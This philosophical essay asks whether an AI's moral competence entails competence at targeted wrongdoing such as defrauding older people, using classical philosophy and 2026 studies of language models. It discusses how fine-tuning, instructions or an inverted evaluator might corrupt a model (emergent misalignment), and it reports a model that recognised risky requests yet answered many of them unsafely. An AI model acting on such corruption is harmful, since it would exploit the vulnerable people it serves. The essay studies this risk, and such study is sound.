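# Does Moral Competence in an AI Entail Competence at Targeted Wrongdoing?

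## What the question asks

A morally competent agent is, roughly, one that sees what matters morally in a situation and acts well because of it. Such an agent seems to need to know a lot about what hurts people, and philosophers since Plato have asked whether that knowledge also makes the agent good at hurting them. The question is now a practical one because AI systems advise people and manage their affairs.

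An AI assistant that manages an 80-year-old woman's money has to know which scams would fool her in order to protect her, such as a call from someone who sounds like her grandson in trouble, an "adviser" who promises high returns at no risk, or a free health check that ends in a large bill. Someone who wanted to defraud her would have to know the same things. Such fraud is common. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, about 60 percent more than the year before, according to *New FBI Report*, a summary of the FBI's annual figures by AARP, the American association for older people.

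The overlap turns up in practice. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, set out to teach older adults in China to spot online fraud. They collected 103 real cases from news reports, banks and official announcements, and drew from them a list of fraudsters' tactics, such as posing as a medical expert or exaggerating an illness to cause anxiety. Entries from that list went into the reading material for 144 learners. The same entries went into the instructions for GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which then played the fraudster in a chat with some of those learners. So one list served both to build a simulated swindler and to train people against real ones. (The training worked, at least at first: learners who had chatted with the fake fraudster identified the tactics better than learners who had only read about them, though the difference had gone by a follow-up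 test.)

A protector may need more than the list. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (2026) analysed posts about older people and scams on Reddit and on the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba. In 68 percent of the 3,979 posts with a recorded outcome, the older person resisted the family's warning or stayed involved with the scammer. Relatives probably post more often when a warning has failed, so the true share may well be lower. Still, a daughter who can only say "he's lying" about a man her mother met online will often fail to persuade her. To succeed, she has to understand what the man offers her mother, which is a large part of what he knows.

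### Moral competence

Most recent work on moral competence in AI takes its definition from a 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. An assistant that tells its client to hang up on a caller who is after her savings has performed well. It has shown competence if it gave that advice because her savings were at risk, but not if it did so only because the caller mentioned gift cards and its training text happened to pair those words with a warning.

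The terms echo the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between a speaker's knowledge of a language and the use of it on a given occasion, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. With people, we usually infer the knowledge from the use. Haas and colleagues think this inference is unsafe for language models, because a good answer may come from reproducing patterns in the training text rather than from reasoning about the case. They call this the facsimile problem. The training text contains the standard moral test questions and commentary on them.

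They also stress that what is morally relevant depends on context. UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where the co-author Joshua May teaches, gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine if the lie hides a surprise party. A competent agent has to take the party into account and ignore irrelevant details such as the day of the week. May does not think current AI systems are morally competent, though he allows that "future AI systems might" be.

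Other definitions are stricter or looser. Freire and colleagues describe a strong sense that covers only agents "capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility, and concern for others", and they hold that no current language model qualifies. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define moral competence simply as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. The choice of definition affects the answer. On the looser definition, an agent that blindly followed sound rules might count as competent while knowing almost nothing about what hurts people. An agent that lost its concern for others would immediately stop being morally competent on the strong definition, whatever it still knew. A middle definition suits the question best. It treats moral competence as the capacity to pick out what matters morally in a situation and to judge and act well because of it.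 This requires the right reasons and leaves open whether any feeling must accompany them.

Several papers from 2026 have tested whether any existing system meets that standard, and they disagree. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) put nine language models through three workplace dilemmas. In one, a model working in customer support has to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it for lack of money. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, recommended the upgrade in 96 percent of runs when it cost almost nothing and in 2 percent when it would take half the customer's pension, which looks like sensitivity to a morally relevant difference. But rewording the dilemmas without changing anything of moral importance also affected the models' choices, in the worst case moving a model's rate of choosing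 an action by 99 percentage points.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested an even more basic requirement for weighing wrongs against one another, which is that an agent that holds A worse than B and B worse than C must also hold A worse than C. Across five models, only 36 of 60 sets of paired choices fitted a single ranking, even on the most lenient single-ranking test, and swapping the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so they might do better with it on. They also note that a model with no moral competence could pass, so the test can only provide evidence against competence.

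Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They asked models to list what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should cover, as professional philosophers had already done. Three leading models captured between 84 and 89 percent of what the philosophers had listed, while the same models' free-form answers covered only about 70 percent. Much of what follows concerns what models know, and on that question I would put most weight on this gap.

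### Targeted wrongdoing and entailment

Targeted wrongdoing means deliberately harming or wronging a chosen victim by means suited to that victim. One example is a phone scammer who learns the name of the victim's grandson, and that he is travelling this week, and uses both facts to deceive the victim. A bank clerk who misreads a form and loses a client's savings doesn't meet the definition, because the harm is unintended. Nor does a spammer who sends the same false lottery notice to a million addresses, because he intends harm but doesn't tailor the message to any of the recipients. Competence at targeted wrongdoing requires succeeding fairly reliably with different victims.

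The claim that moral competence *entails* competence at targeted wrongdoing means that no agent could have the first without the second. One possible agent with only moral competence would therefore refute it. Finding many agents with both would not prove it, because that would show only that the two often occur together.

Research on moral competence already contains a refutation of this kind. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, asked nine models to defend their moral verdicts against critical questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, failing in 1 percent of scored cases. In the workplace dilemmas of Libert and colleagues, the same model had the lowest overall score of the nine for coherent verdicts. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that skill at defending a verdict does not entail being able to stick to it. (GPT-5.4 was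 also one of the two judges of the defences, so its first place deserves some caution, but the conclusion does not need a first place.)

Strict entailment is easy to refute, perhaps too easy. An adviser who can neither speak nor move could still be wise, but could not swindle anyone. Much of the interest lies in the looser question of how closely the two competences go together in agents that exist or that someone could build.

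### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that a good agent could always be a dangerous one may mean any of three things.

- The *knowledge claim* is that what a morally competent agent knows includes most of what targeted wrongdoing requires.
- The *ability claim* is that a morally competent agent is able to do targeted wrong well.
- The *inversion claim* is that a small change to a morally competent agent always suffices to make it a competent wrongdoer.

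Much of the knowledge claim's appeal comes from two-way skills such as medicine, where the same knowledge lets a doctor heal people or make them sick. But a person can accept the knowledge claim and reject the ability claim. A retired fraud detective could know every script by heart and still make a terrible fraudster because her voice shakes whenever she lies.

For the inversion claim, suppose a hospice nurse knows what each of his patients fears most because they confide in him, and they confide in him because he cares about them. If he turned cruel overnight, he could do damage for a day or two. Then the patients would notice and stop confiding in him, and he would not learn what his next patients feared. Someone who thinks moral knowledge generally depends on care in this way can grant that the nurse knows how to hurt people and still deny that a small change would make him good at it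 for long.

Either the ability claim or the inversion claim can also be true without the other. A small change in the detective's circumstances, such as working by text message, where nobody hears her voice, would remove her obstacle. A reformed con man may keep all his old ability but need years of bitterness before he would use it.

The inversion claim depends on what counts as a "small" change. In a machine, it might mean reversing the sign of one number in the evaluator, the part of a system that scores predicted outcomes as better or worse. It might also mean a few thousand training examples or one sentence of instructions. There is no comparable measure for people, so the claim is much clearer about machines. Because the claim says "always", one morally competent agent that resists every small change would refute it.

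Someone can also accept the knowledge claim without being very worried by it, if the knowledge is inert. *Inert knowledge* is knowledge of how to do wrong that plays no part in an agent's choice of ends or means, except to recognise and prevent wrong. This standard is demanding because it covers means as well as ends. Suppose the assistant knows that its client panics at any mention of hospital bills, and uses that panic to hurry her into a safer savings account. Its knowledge is not inert, even though its end is kind, because it used that knowledge to choose its means.

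### What a reader needs to know about language models

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, describe how developers usually pretrain a model and then train it further in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. That text includes crime novels, court reports and consumer warnings, so a model can learn a good deal about fraud before anyone has tried to make it behave well.

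Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. In *GrandGuard*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, mainly on examples of risks to older people. Its accuracy at spotting risky requests rose from 63 to 96 percent. Fine-tuning can also do damage. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad example leads to many kinds of bad behaviour.

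A persona is the character that a model presents and acts from in a conversation. In the study by Deng and colleagues, written instructions and a few sample dialogues produced the fraudster persona without retraining.

An agent's abilities also differ from its *disposition*, which is what it tends to do. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) describes an effort to generate artificial scam conversations for research on detecting fraud. The team first tried Anthropic's Claude, which would not play the scammer adequately even when told the purpose, so they switched to Qwen, a model they could run on their own machines. The paper attributes Claude's failure to its safety training. If that is right, the episode shows a disposition and is little evidence of whether Claude could have written a good scam.

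A model can evidently also fail to act on a danger it recognises. Fan and colleagues showed models requests that would be risky for an older person. When asked directly, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 95 percent of them as unsafe, yet only 45 percent of its answers to such requests were safe. This is evidence against the hope that moral knowledge alone will produce good conduct. However, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), passing or failing a single test does not prove that a model has or lacks a capacity.

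### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can refute a strict entailment with a single possible counterexample, but it cannot establish how often knowledge and ability go together in real agents, or how small a change would turn one of those agents toward wrongdoing. Experiments on people can test whether understanding others helps with both kindness and cruelty. This bears on the knowledge claim, though the results may not carry over to minds built differently. Comparisons between groups of people can show that moral knowledge and good conduct do not always occur together, but they provide almost no evidence on the inversion claim because they do not show how a small change would affect a particular good person.

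Machines whose goal someone has reversed give the most direct evidence on inversion, but only for those machines, and a system that designs molecules or plays a game may have no moral competence to invert. Training experiments on language models come closer to the question, and can measure how little retraining it takes to corrupt a model. But it is disputed whether such models are morally competent or merely perform well, and a failed attempt to corrupt one may mean only that nobody found the right method. The conduct of released models is mainly evidence of what they are disposed to do. A model that carries out a targeted fraud is clearly able to, but a model with the same ability could also behave harmlessly for years.

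## The argument that one skill serves both good and harm

The oldest argument for the ability claim comes from two dialogues that Plato wrote in the fourth century BC. In both, the main speaker is Plato's teacher Socrates, who treats justice as if it were a craft like medicine or boxing, and none of the speakers is happy with the result.

### The guard who would make a good thief

The shorter version is in the first book of Plato's *Republic* (Paul Shorey's translation, 1930). Polemarchus holds that justice means helping friends and harming enemies. Socrates asks what a just man is useful for in peacetime, since someone who knows horses is more help in buying a horse, and a shipwright is more help in buying a ship. Polemarchus eventually answers that a just man is the best partner when you want your money kept safe.

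Socrates then says that the boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one. Whoever knows best how to guard against a disease is also best at secretly giving it to someone. A good guardian of an army is good at stealing a march on the enemy. Socrates concludes that a skilful guardian of anything is also a skilful thief of it, so the just man, who is good at guarding money, must be good at stealing it. Polemarchus replies that he no longer knows what he meant.

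Shorey calls the fallacy intentional. He notes that Socrates shifts between two forms of a Greek verb, one for guarding a thing and one for guarding against a thing. The shift matters because a watchman can keep money safe by sitting on the chest all night without learning anything about burglary. The disease example is much better, because someone who knows how to stop an infection from spreading probably knows how it spreads.

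### The best liar

Plato's *Hippias Minor* (Harold North Fowler's translation, 1926) has a longer and stranger version of the argument. Hippias, a sophist (a travelling teacher who charges for his lessons), has just lectured on Homer. He thinks Achilles is truthful and Odysseus is a liar, and that truthful men and liars are opposite kinds of men. Socrates gets him to agree that liars are capable people who know what they are doing and can say false things whenever they wish.

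Hippias is proud of his arithmetic, so Socrates has him imagine that someone asks what three times seven hundred is. If Hippias wished to lie, he could give a wrong answer every time, whereas an ignorant man trying to lie might give the right answer by accident. The good calculator is therefore the person best able both to lie and to tell the truth about arithmetic. Socrates says the same of geometry and astronomy, and Hippias cannot think of a field where this is not true.

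Arithmetic is an odd choice of example, since an ignorant man who answers "nine" will almost certainly be wrong. The point works better with a yes-or-no question. Someone who doesn't know whether a mushroom is poisonous, and wants to mislead you about it, will tell you the truth about half the time. The point also works better if the liar wants you to believe him, because nobody would believe "nine". Socrates is talking about reliable deception, and competence at targeted wrongdoing also includes reliability.

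### The man who does wrong on purpose

Hippias objects that Achilles never meant to deceive anyone. Achilles announced that he would sail home and stayed only because the army was in trouble, whereas Odysseus lies on purpose. Socrates replies that this makes Odysseus the better man. Hippias is appalled and points out that the law punishes deliberate wrongs more severely than accidental ones.

Socrates answers with a long run of cases. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can't go any faster. The same is true of a wrestler who falls on purpose, a singer who goes out of tune on purpose and an archer who misses on purpose. A doctor who harms a patient's body deliberately knows more medicine than one who does it by blundering. He even asks whether Hippias would rather have feet that limp when he chooses or feet that limp anyway. Then he turns to justice, and the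 argument goes like this:

1. Justice is a power of the soul, or a kind of knowledge, or both.
2. So the more powerful and wiser soul is the more just one.
3. That soul is also the better one, and it has more power to do both good and disgraceful acts.
4. When it does something disgraceful, it does so voluntarily, through its power and skill, whereas a bad soul does so involuntarily.
5. To do injustice is to do evil acts, and a good man is a man with a good soul.
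6. So whoever does injustice voluntarily, "if there be such a man", is the good man.

Hippias says he can't agree with this. Socrates says he can't agree with himself about it either.

Step 3 contains the ability claim. Step 4 goes further, and the examples don't support it. A slow runner can also dawdle on purpose, so running slowly on purpose does not prove that someone is a good runner. Likewise, a stupid and brutal man can hit someone deliberately. The examples do suggest that a skilled person has a choice that an unskilled person lacks. That gives some reason to think that a good man *could* do wrong skilfully, which is all the ability claim needs, but no reason to think that deliberate wrongdoers are good.

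Scholars have paid a lot of attention to the words "if there be such a man", because in other dialogues Socrates holds that nobody does wrong voluntarily. If he is right, nobody fits the description in step 6, and the conclusion is true without implying that any good person does wrong voluntarily. Hannan (2021), in *The Socratic Paradoxes and Plato's Epistemology*, reports that most scholars who discuss the phrase take it as a hint that Socrates does not mean what he has just argued. Hannan disagrees. On her reading, Socrates has not yet decided that voluntary wrongdoing is impossible, and the trouble he runs into here gives him a reason to start believing it.

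Whichever of them is right, the proviso concerns only what good people do, so it might settle a good man's disposition but doesn't affect the claim about his ability. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates says that a person has power if he does what he wishes when he wishes, leaving aside illness and the like. A good man who never wishes to do injustice can still meet that definition, because what matters is whether he would succeed if he did wish to.

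### Why a doctor can poison and a fire cannot cool

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle tried to explain why the same skill can produce opposite results. He writes that a hot thing can only heat, whereas a doctor's skill can make people ill as well as healthy. He argues that a craft rests on an account of what the craftsman is trying to produce, and anyone who has an account of a thing can work out its opposite by taking the thing away.

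Many ancient doctors thought that health was the right balance of elements in the body. A doctor who holds this view reasons backwards from it until he reaches something he can do himself. The patient needs balance to be healthy and warmth to be balanced, and the doctor can supply warmth. (Grgić (2020), in *Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action*, quotes this chain from another part of the same work.) A doctor who wanted the patient ill could use the same reasoning and take away the patient's blankets. He would not need a separate science of disease, because on this view disease is just the lack of that balance.

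Aristotle says, though, that the account applies to health by its own nature and to disease only "accidentally". *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) attributes this difference to health being one condition, while there are innumerable ways to fall short of it. A doctor can therefore easily cause some harm or other. But a poisoner who wants his victim to die slowly, of something that looks like old age, needs one particular way of falling short, and he can't learn which from the account of health. Aristotle also remarks, at the end of the chapter, that someone who can do a thing well can do it, but someone who can do it can't always do it well. His explanation therefore shows that a doctor can cause disease, but not that a doctor can get away with it, as the expert in the *Republic* does.

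Three chapters later, Aristotle explains what makes a doctor heal rather than harm. If a skill worked automatically, as fire heats any cold thing close enough to it, the skill would have to produce both of its opposite results at once, which is impossible. He concludes that desire or choice must decide whether the doctor cures the patient, kills him or does neither. Nawar (2021), in *Dynamic Modalities and Teleological Agency*, quotes a similar remark from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, that a man is a sophist because of his choices and not because of his abilities, which an honest debater shares.

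This is also an early source for the inversion claim. If a healer and a poisoner differ only in what they want, then changing what the healer wants is enough to make him a poisoner. Aristotle doesn't say such a change is small, and in a person it might be enormous.

Philosophers still argue about what sort of power this is. Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward think that human agency is a power to do something or not do it, and Kim Frost thinks that a power like medicine is a power to do either of two contrary things. All three trace their views to Aristotle, but *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* argues that he held neither view. On its reading, to exercise medical knowledge is only to understand health or disease. Bringing either about also requires a desire and reasoning about means.

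The dispute affects how much the argument proves. If Frost is right, anyone who has medical skill already has the ability to harm. On the 2026 reading, the skill supplies only the knowledge of both results, and the ability belongs to a whole person who can also want things and plan. The argument then supports the knowledge claim directly but needs further premises to support the ability claim. The 2026 reading seems closer to Aristotle's text, because he explains the two directions by what an account lets you understand, without mentioning action.

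Grgić goes further and argues that a doctor, as a doctor, cannot choose to harm. For Aristotle, people deliberate about means and not about ends, so a doctor as such never considers whether to heal. If he poisons his aunt, he does it as something else, perhaps as her heir. Grgić is probably right about Aristotle, but the point is mostly about how to describe the murder. The aunt dies under either description, and Grgić accepts that the poisoner draws on his medical knowledge.

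### What is the opposite of acting justly?

Socrates and Aristotle both say that a skill covers "opposites", but they don't always mean the same thing by this. Nawar distinguishes three meanings. We should ask whether each fits justice as well as it fits medicine.

The *Republic* treats guarding against something as the opposite of doing it. Nawar finds it implausible that one skill covers both, even in boxing, since some boxers hit hard and others are good at not getting hit. Many crafts, such as shoemaking, also involve nothing to guard against. Some just people clearly do guard against wrongdoing, and an assistant that protects an old woman's savings has to know how swindlers work. But the comparison doesn't apply to the many decent people who pay their debts and keep their promises but protect nobody in particular, and who may be easy to rob themselves. Even for people who do protect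 others, it supports the knowledge claim better than the ability claim, for the same reason that a boxer with an excellent defence may have a weak punch.

The second half of the *Hippias Minor* treats doing something badly as the opposite of doing it well. This idea extends easily to justice. A judge who knows the fair sentence in every case can reliably avoid giving it, while a judge with no sense of fairness will sometimes give it by luck. But doing something badly on purpose takes little skill. Anyone who can run can lose a race. Losing without making the crowd suspicious is harder, but that takes acting skill, which a fast runner may not have. Likewise, a fair-minded judge can easily be unfair. It doesn't follow that she could ruin a chosen defendant and have the verdict survive an appeal.

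The third meaning is producing contrary results, as a doctor can produce health or illness, and I think the argument is strongest here. Nawar explains that a patient may be too hot or too cold, so every competent healer must be able to both warm and cool the body. A healer who can do both can also warm a patient who is already too hot. He has practical skill at this harmful act, not just knowledge from reading, because he warms other patients to heal them.

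Some of justice seems to involve an ability like this. To look after its client well, the assistant must be able to raise her fear about the caller who claims to be her grandson and lower her fear about a letter from her real bank. A swindler needs the same two abilities but uses them on the opposite occasions. So an agent whose goodness consists partly in managing other people's feelings and beliefs would regularly practice the techniques of manipulation, even if it never manipulated anyone. Teachers, nurses, negotiators and good friends are all in this position to some extent. But much of justice, such as returning a borrowed book, does not require an ability to produce opposite effects.

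Even some crafts do not give a person the skill to produce opposite results. Nawar wonders what contrary result a cobbler is supposed to produce. Aristotle says that the same power serves for building a house and for demolishing it, but Grgić points out that nobody needed to be a builder to knock down a small Greek house made of clay bricks. If there are such exceptions, showing that justice is a craft would not quite be enough to show that it also gives a person skill at injustice.

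### Did Socrates mean it?

Scholars have found the conclusion of the *Hippias Minor* so unpleasant that a few in the nineteenth century denied that Plato wrote the dialogue. Plato almost certainly did write it, since Aristotle mentions it. Critics often complain that Socrates cheats by using "good" to mean "good at running" in one line and "morally good" a few lines later.

Weiss (1981), in *Ο 'Αγαθός As Ό Δυνατός in the Hippias Minor*, argues that Socrates doesn't cheat. The Greek in her title means "the good man as the able man", and she thinks "good" means "able" throughout. Hippias accepted the connection near the start, when he agreed that the ablest and wisest man at arithmetic is also the best at it. By the end, Socrates has named justice as what the good man is good at. So the conclusion is only that whoever does injustice at will is skilled in justice, which isn't meant as praise.

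If Weiss is right, the dialogue is more relevant to the present question than it seems, because moral competence is also a capacity, and her able man resembles a morally competent agent more than a saint. Her reading removes the pun but leaves the gap in step 4, since an unskilled man can still do wrong deliberately.

Others read the argument as a reduction to absurdity, in which Socrates draws out an impossible result to discredit a premise. The historian Theodor Gomperz thought its target was the idea that action depends only on knowledge, and its lesson was that the choice of ends matters too. On this view, the reader should reject step 1, the comparison between virtue and craft. This reading fits Socrates' evident discomfort at the end, but it fits less well with a passage Hannan points to in another dialogue, the *Crito*. There Socrates is talking to an old friend, not trying to embarrass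 a sophist, and he wishes that most people could do the greatest evils, because then they could also do the greatest good.

A third group thinks Socrates was serious. Hannan reports that Jones and Sharma, in a 2017 paper, read Socrates as accepting that the voluntary wrongdoer is better, but avoiding the nasty consequences by adding that injustice never benefits the person who does it. An expert in justice would know this, and so would never want to be unjust. Hannan himself thinks Socrates wants to keep what is right on both sides. Socrates finds his own examples convincing, but he also agrees with Hippias that we forgive people who do wrong unwillingly. Both can be true if voluntary injustice never happens.

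The text doesn't settle which reading is right, but the ability claim may not depend on the answer. Although Weiss, Jones and Sharma, and Hannan disagree about nearly everything else, they all read Socrates' able man as keeping his power to do disgraceful things. He loses that power only if the argument is read as a reduction to absurdity, which denies that virtue is a craft.

### If virtue is a skill

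If virtue is a skill of the kind Aristotle describes, a just person has an account of what justice is and can work out from it what injustice would be in a given case. Nawar suggests that Aristotle's view of such skills is roughly that someone who has one and attempts either of two contrary things will succeed most of the time. Applied to justice, this is very nearly the ability claim. It would still leave open whether the just person would ever do wrong, and how well she could, since some injustices are easier to carry out than a slow poisoning.

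The argument depends mostly on the "if". When Socrates asks whether justice must be a power, knowledge, or both, Hippias says yes, and neither of them gives a reason. There are at least two ways to resist. One is to doubt that good people have the kind of account that a doctor has. Nawar notes that it is unclear whether Aristotle thought that experience without an account enables both good and harm. A woman who has become kind through long practice may respond to the right things without being able to explain them. In that case, Aristotle's explanation gives no reason to expect her to be good at cruelty.

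The other reply is to grant that justice is a power but deny that it works in both directions. Heat, for example, is a power to warm but not to chill. Aristotle denies that virtues of character work in both directions, and Socrates had already used the example of heat in the *Republic*. Shortly after arguing that the just man is a thief, he tells Polemarchus that it is no more the function of a good man to harm people than it is the function of heat to chill.

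## The argument that goodness cannot be misused

Socrates did not develop his comparison with heat. Aristotle built a theory on much the same idea, in which a good man never voluntarily does anything bad even though he has the cunning to do it. Aristotle never set out the theory's four steps together. The first three come from his *Nicomachean Ethics* and the last from Book 8 of his *Eudemian Ethics* (H. Rackham's translation, 1981).

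### Health never makes anyone limp

At the start of his discussion of justice, Aristotle separates sciences and capacities from states of character. The same science deals with both of two contraries, but a state of character produces only its own kind of action. His example is health, which makes a man walk as healthy people walk. A healthy man can fake a limp, but his health doesn't cause the limp.

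Aristotle takes justice to be the state that disposes people to do just things, and makes them act justly and wish for what is just. Because the wish is part of the definition, a judge who starts selling verdicts has lost her justice or never had it, so she isn't misusing it.

None of this counts against the knowledge claim. A few lines later, Aristotle remarks that anyone who knows what good condition is also knows what bad condition is. If good condition is firm flesh, bad condition is flabby flesh. In the previous book, he describes a witty man who has both this kind of knowledge and a fixed character. Aristotle calls a jest a sort of abuse and says of the witty man that there are "jokes he will not make". Similarly, a tactful dinner guest may know which remark about the host's divorce would get the biggest laugh and still not make it.

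But acting justly takes thought, as healing does and being healthy doesn't, so it isn't clear why justice should be like health and not like medicine. Blumenfeld's *The Role of Potentiality in Aristotle's Ethics* describes virtue as a rational capacity, and reports Aristotle's view in the *Metaphysics* that a rational power can produce contrary outcomes. So Aristotle needs some reason to make virtue an exception.

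### Mistakes on purpose

Aristotle agrees with Socrates about runners who lose on purpose, but rejects extending the point to justice. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that deliberate error is less bad than accidental error in a craft, but worse in practical wisdom and the virtues. He concludes that practical wisdom, which is excellence in deliberating about how to live well as a whole, isn't a craft.

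Philippa Foot gave a modern example in her essay "Virtues and Vices" (1978). A teacher who misspells a word on the blackboard to make a point can answer criticism of her spelling by saying she did it deliberately, but a man accused of cruelty can't clear himself that way.

The contrast is real, but it concerns how people judge one another. We call someone a good speller because of what she can do, but kind because of what she does and wants. A man who is cruel on purpose may understand his victim perfectly. So the point about deliberate error supports Aristotle's account of what virtue is, but it doesn't settle what a virtuous person could do if she tried.

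### Cleverness and the proud brother

Aristotle calls the power to carry out the means to any end *deinotes*, or cleverness. In the Standard Ebooks translation, this power "merits praise" if the end is noble and is "the power of the villain" if the end is base. Practical wisdom differs from cleverness but requires it.

Good character makes the difference between the two. Reasoning about what to do starts from some idea of what is best, and Aristotle thinks that only a good person has the right idea, because vice distorts it. A bad man can still reason well from a bad starting point. Three chapters earlier, Aristotle says that such a man may calculate correctly and get what he was after, although it is a great evil.

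*Reason in Action in Aristotle*, a close reading of the chapter on cleverness, points out that people commonly used the Greek word for those who got their way by deceit. Aristotle makes the word neutral and holds that every wise person must be clever. The paper's example is a woman whose brother and his wife have been out of work for months. He is proud and will probably refuse help. After several weeks she decides to offer him money, but she still has to work out how. She talks to him briefly at home, sees that this won't work, and takes him out to lunch to soften him to the idea.

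A swindler who wanted the brother's signature on a ruinous loan might also suggest lunch, since he would have to notice the same pride and find a way around it. This comes close to the ability claim, and it follows from Aristotle's own account. If wisdom includes cleverness, a wise person is good at getting results, and many of the results that matter in ethics depend on other people.

*Reason in Action in Aristotle* also argues that a virtuous act has to express the agent's knowledge of what is fine, so a person without wisdom can only do something that looks the same. It compares a Spanish speaker with someone who imitates the sounds perfectly but doesn't know the language, and so isn't speaking Spanish. This may well be right about virtue, but it does little to protect the brother, because a swindler only needs to imitate generosity well enough to get the papers signed.

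### Nothing above wisdom to divert it

The most ambitious part of the theory is in the *Eudemian Ethics*. Aristotle starts with the different ways to use an eye. You can see with it, make yourself see double, or sell it. Knowledge can also be misused. Someone who misspells a word on purpose uses knowledge as if it were ignorance. If the virtues were kinds of knowledge, Aristotle says, someone could use justice as injustice and act unjustly out of justice. If that is impossible, the virtues can't be kinds of knowledge.

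Practical wisdom gives him more trouble, because it clearly is some kind of knowledge. He has to explain why nobody can use it to act foolishly, and he does so by elimination:

1. When someone misuses an ordinary kind of knowledge, a higher kind diverts it. The teacher misspells the word because she knows how to teach.
2. No knowledge is higher than practical wisdom, so no knowledge can divert it.
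3. Virtue of character can't divert it either, because wisdom directs virtue.
4. Appetite seems to be able to, since it overpowers the reason of a weak-willed man. But if bad appetites could turn wisdom into folly, good appetites should be able to turn folly into wisdom, and a fool with decent feelings would act wisely. Aristotle calls this absurd.
5. So people are wise and good at the same time, and nobody who has practical wisdom misuses it.

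The comparison between good and bad appetites is the weakest part of the argument. A hammer can wreck a watch but can't mend one, and appetites might likewise be able to spoil a mind but not improve it. Scholars have proposed many corrections to the Greek text of this book, so the details of the argument are uncertain.

Midway through the argument, Aristotle concedes that a profligate character can pervert a man's medical knowledge, and that "the just man is capable of all that the unjust man is", because inability is contained in ability. This is very nearly the ability claim, though "capable" might mean only that the just man could do an unjust act, not that he would do it well. Aristotle clearly thinks that a just man still has the power to do wrong, but that he will never use his justice to do it.

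### "Which no one uses badly"

Christian philosophers made the idea part of the definition of virtue. Augustine, in *De libero arbitrio*, a dialogue from the late fourth century, discusses why God gave people free will if they use it to sin. His friend Evodius thinks God should have made free will like justice, which nobody can use wrongly. Augustine replies that good things can be misused. People do cruel things with their hands, for example, but nobody thinks they would be better off without hands.

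Augustine then sorts goods into three grades. Beauty and other bodily goods are the least, because a person can live rightly without them. The powers of the soul are in the middle, because nobody can live rightly without them but anyone can use them wrongly. Virtues are the greatest. The work of virtue is to make good use of everything else, so nobody can use it wrongly, since "no one makes a bad use when he makes a good use."

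That sentence is true by definition. Augustine lists the will and discusses memory and reason alongside it, and a person's knowledge of what frightens her neighbours would presumably belong with these powers and not with the virtues. He also says that the will can turn from good to bad without anything forcing it. When he imagines Evodius asking where this turn comes from, he answers that he doesn't know. So on his account, a virtuous person whose will has turned can misuse her knowledge, even though virtue itself can't be misused.

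In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas defended a definition of virtue drawn from Augustine. In *The Essence of a Virtue*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he defines virtue as a good mental quality that makes a person live rightly, that "no one uses badly", and that God produces in people without their action. Aquinas explains that the clause about bad use separates virtue from things like opinion, which can be true or false. He considers the objection that people who are proud of their virtue use it badly. He replies that a person can have a bad attitude toward virtue but can't act badly from virtue itself.

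*Infused virtue as virtue simply* (Miner, 2018) discusses a dispute over how much weight Aquinas gives this definition, since its final clause doesn't fit virtues people acquire by practice. The dispute matters little here, because Aquinas says that without that clause the definition covers acquired virtues as well.

Aquinas explains more about how virtue differs from skill in *Of The Subject Of Virtue*, the next question of the same work. Grammar makes a man apt to speak correctly but doesn't make him always do so, whereas justice makes a man apt to act justly and also makes him use that aptness rightly. This is clearer than anything in Aristotle, and it makes a possible problem easier to see, which is what happens to a just person's aptness if he loses the steady tendency to use it well. Aquinas would no longer call what remained a virtue. He says that a thief is called "good" only as a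 metaphor, but he doesn't deny that some thieves are excellent at stealing.

### The calm scoundrel and the brave murderer

Immanuel Kant was much less willing to say that virtues cannot be misused. He begins the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by claiming that only a good will is good without limitation. A scoundrel's coolness makes him far more dangerous and, in Kant's view, more hateful, even though self-control and calm reflection seem to be part of a person's inner worth.

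Aristotle could reply that the scoundrel doesn't have the virtue of temperance, only something that resembles it. Kant's example is still a problem for anyone who hopes moral competence will be safe, because calm reflection is surely part of moral competence, as are attention to detail and a good sense of how other people will react. If only the good will can't be misused, an agent's other good qualities can serve good or bad ends, depending on its will.

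Foot asks whether a man who faces real danger to commit a sordid murder for money has performed an act of courage. She thinks people are right to feel uneasy about saying so, and she explains the unease by comparing virtues to substances such as poisons. A poison doesn't act as a poison on everything it touches. Likewise, courage is a virtue, but it may not operate as a virtue in the murderer.

Drefcinski (2025), in *Aristotle's Attainable and Attributable Phronimos*, lists Foot and Alasdair MacIntyre as philosophers who reject Aristotle's tie between wisdom and the virtues because they think virtues can serve wicked ends. This is fair but incomplete, since the comparison with poison lets Foot avoid saying that the murderer acts virtuously. The victim has no reason to care which description is right, because the murderer's hands are equally steady in both cases.

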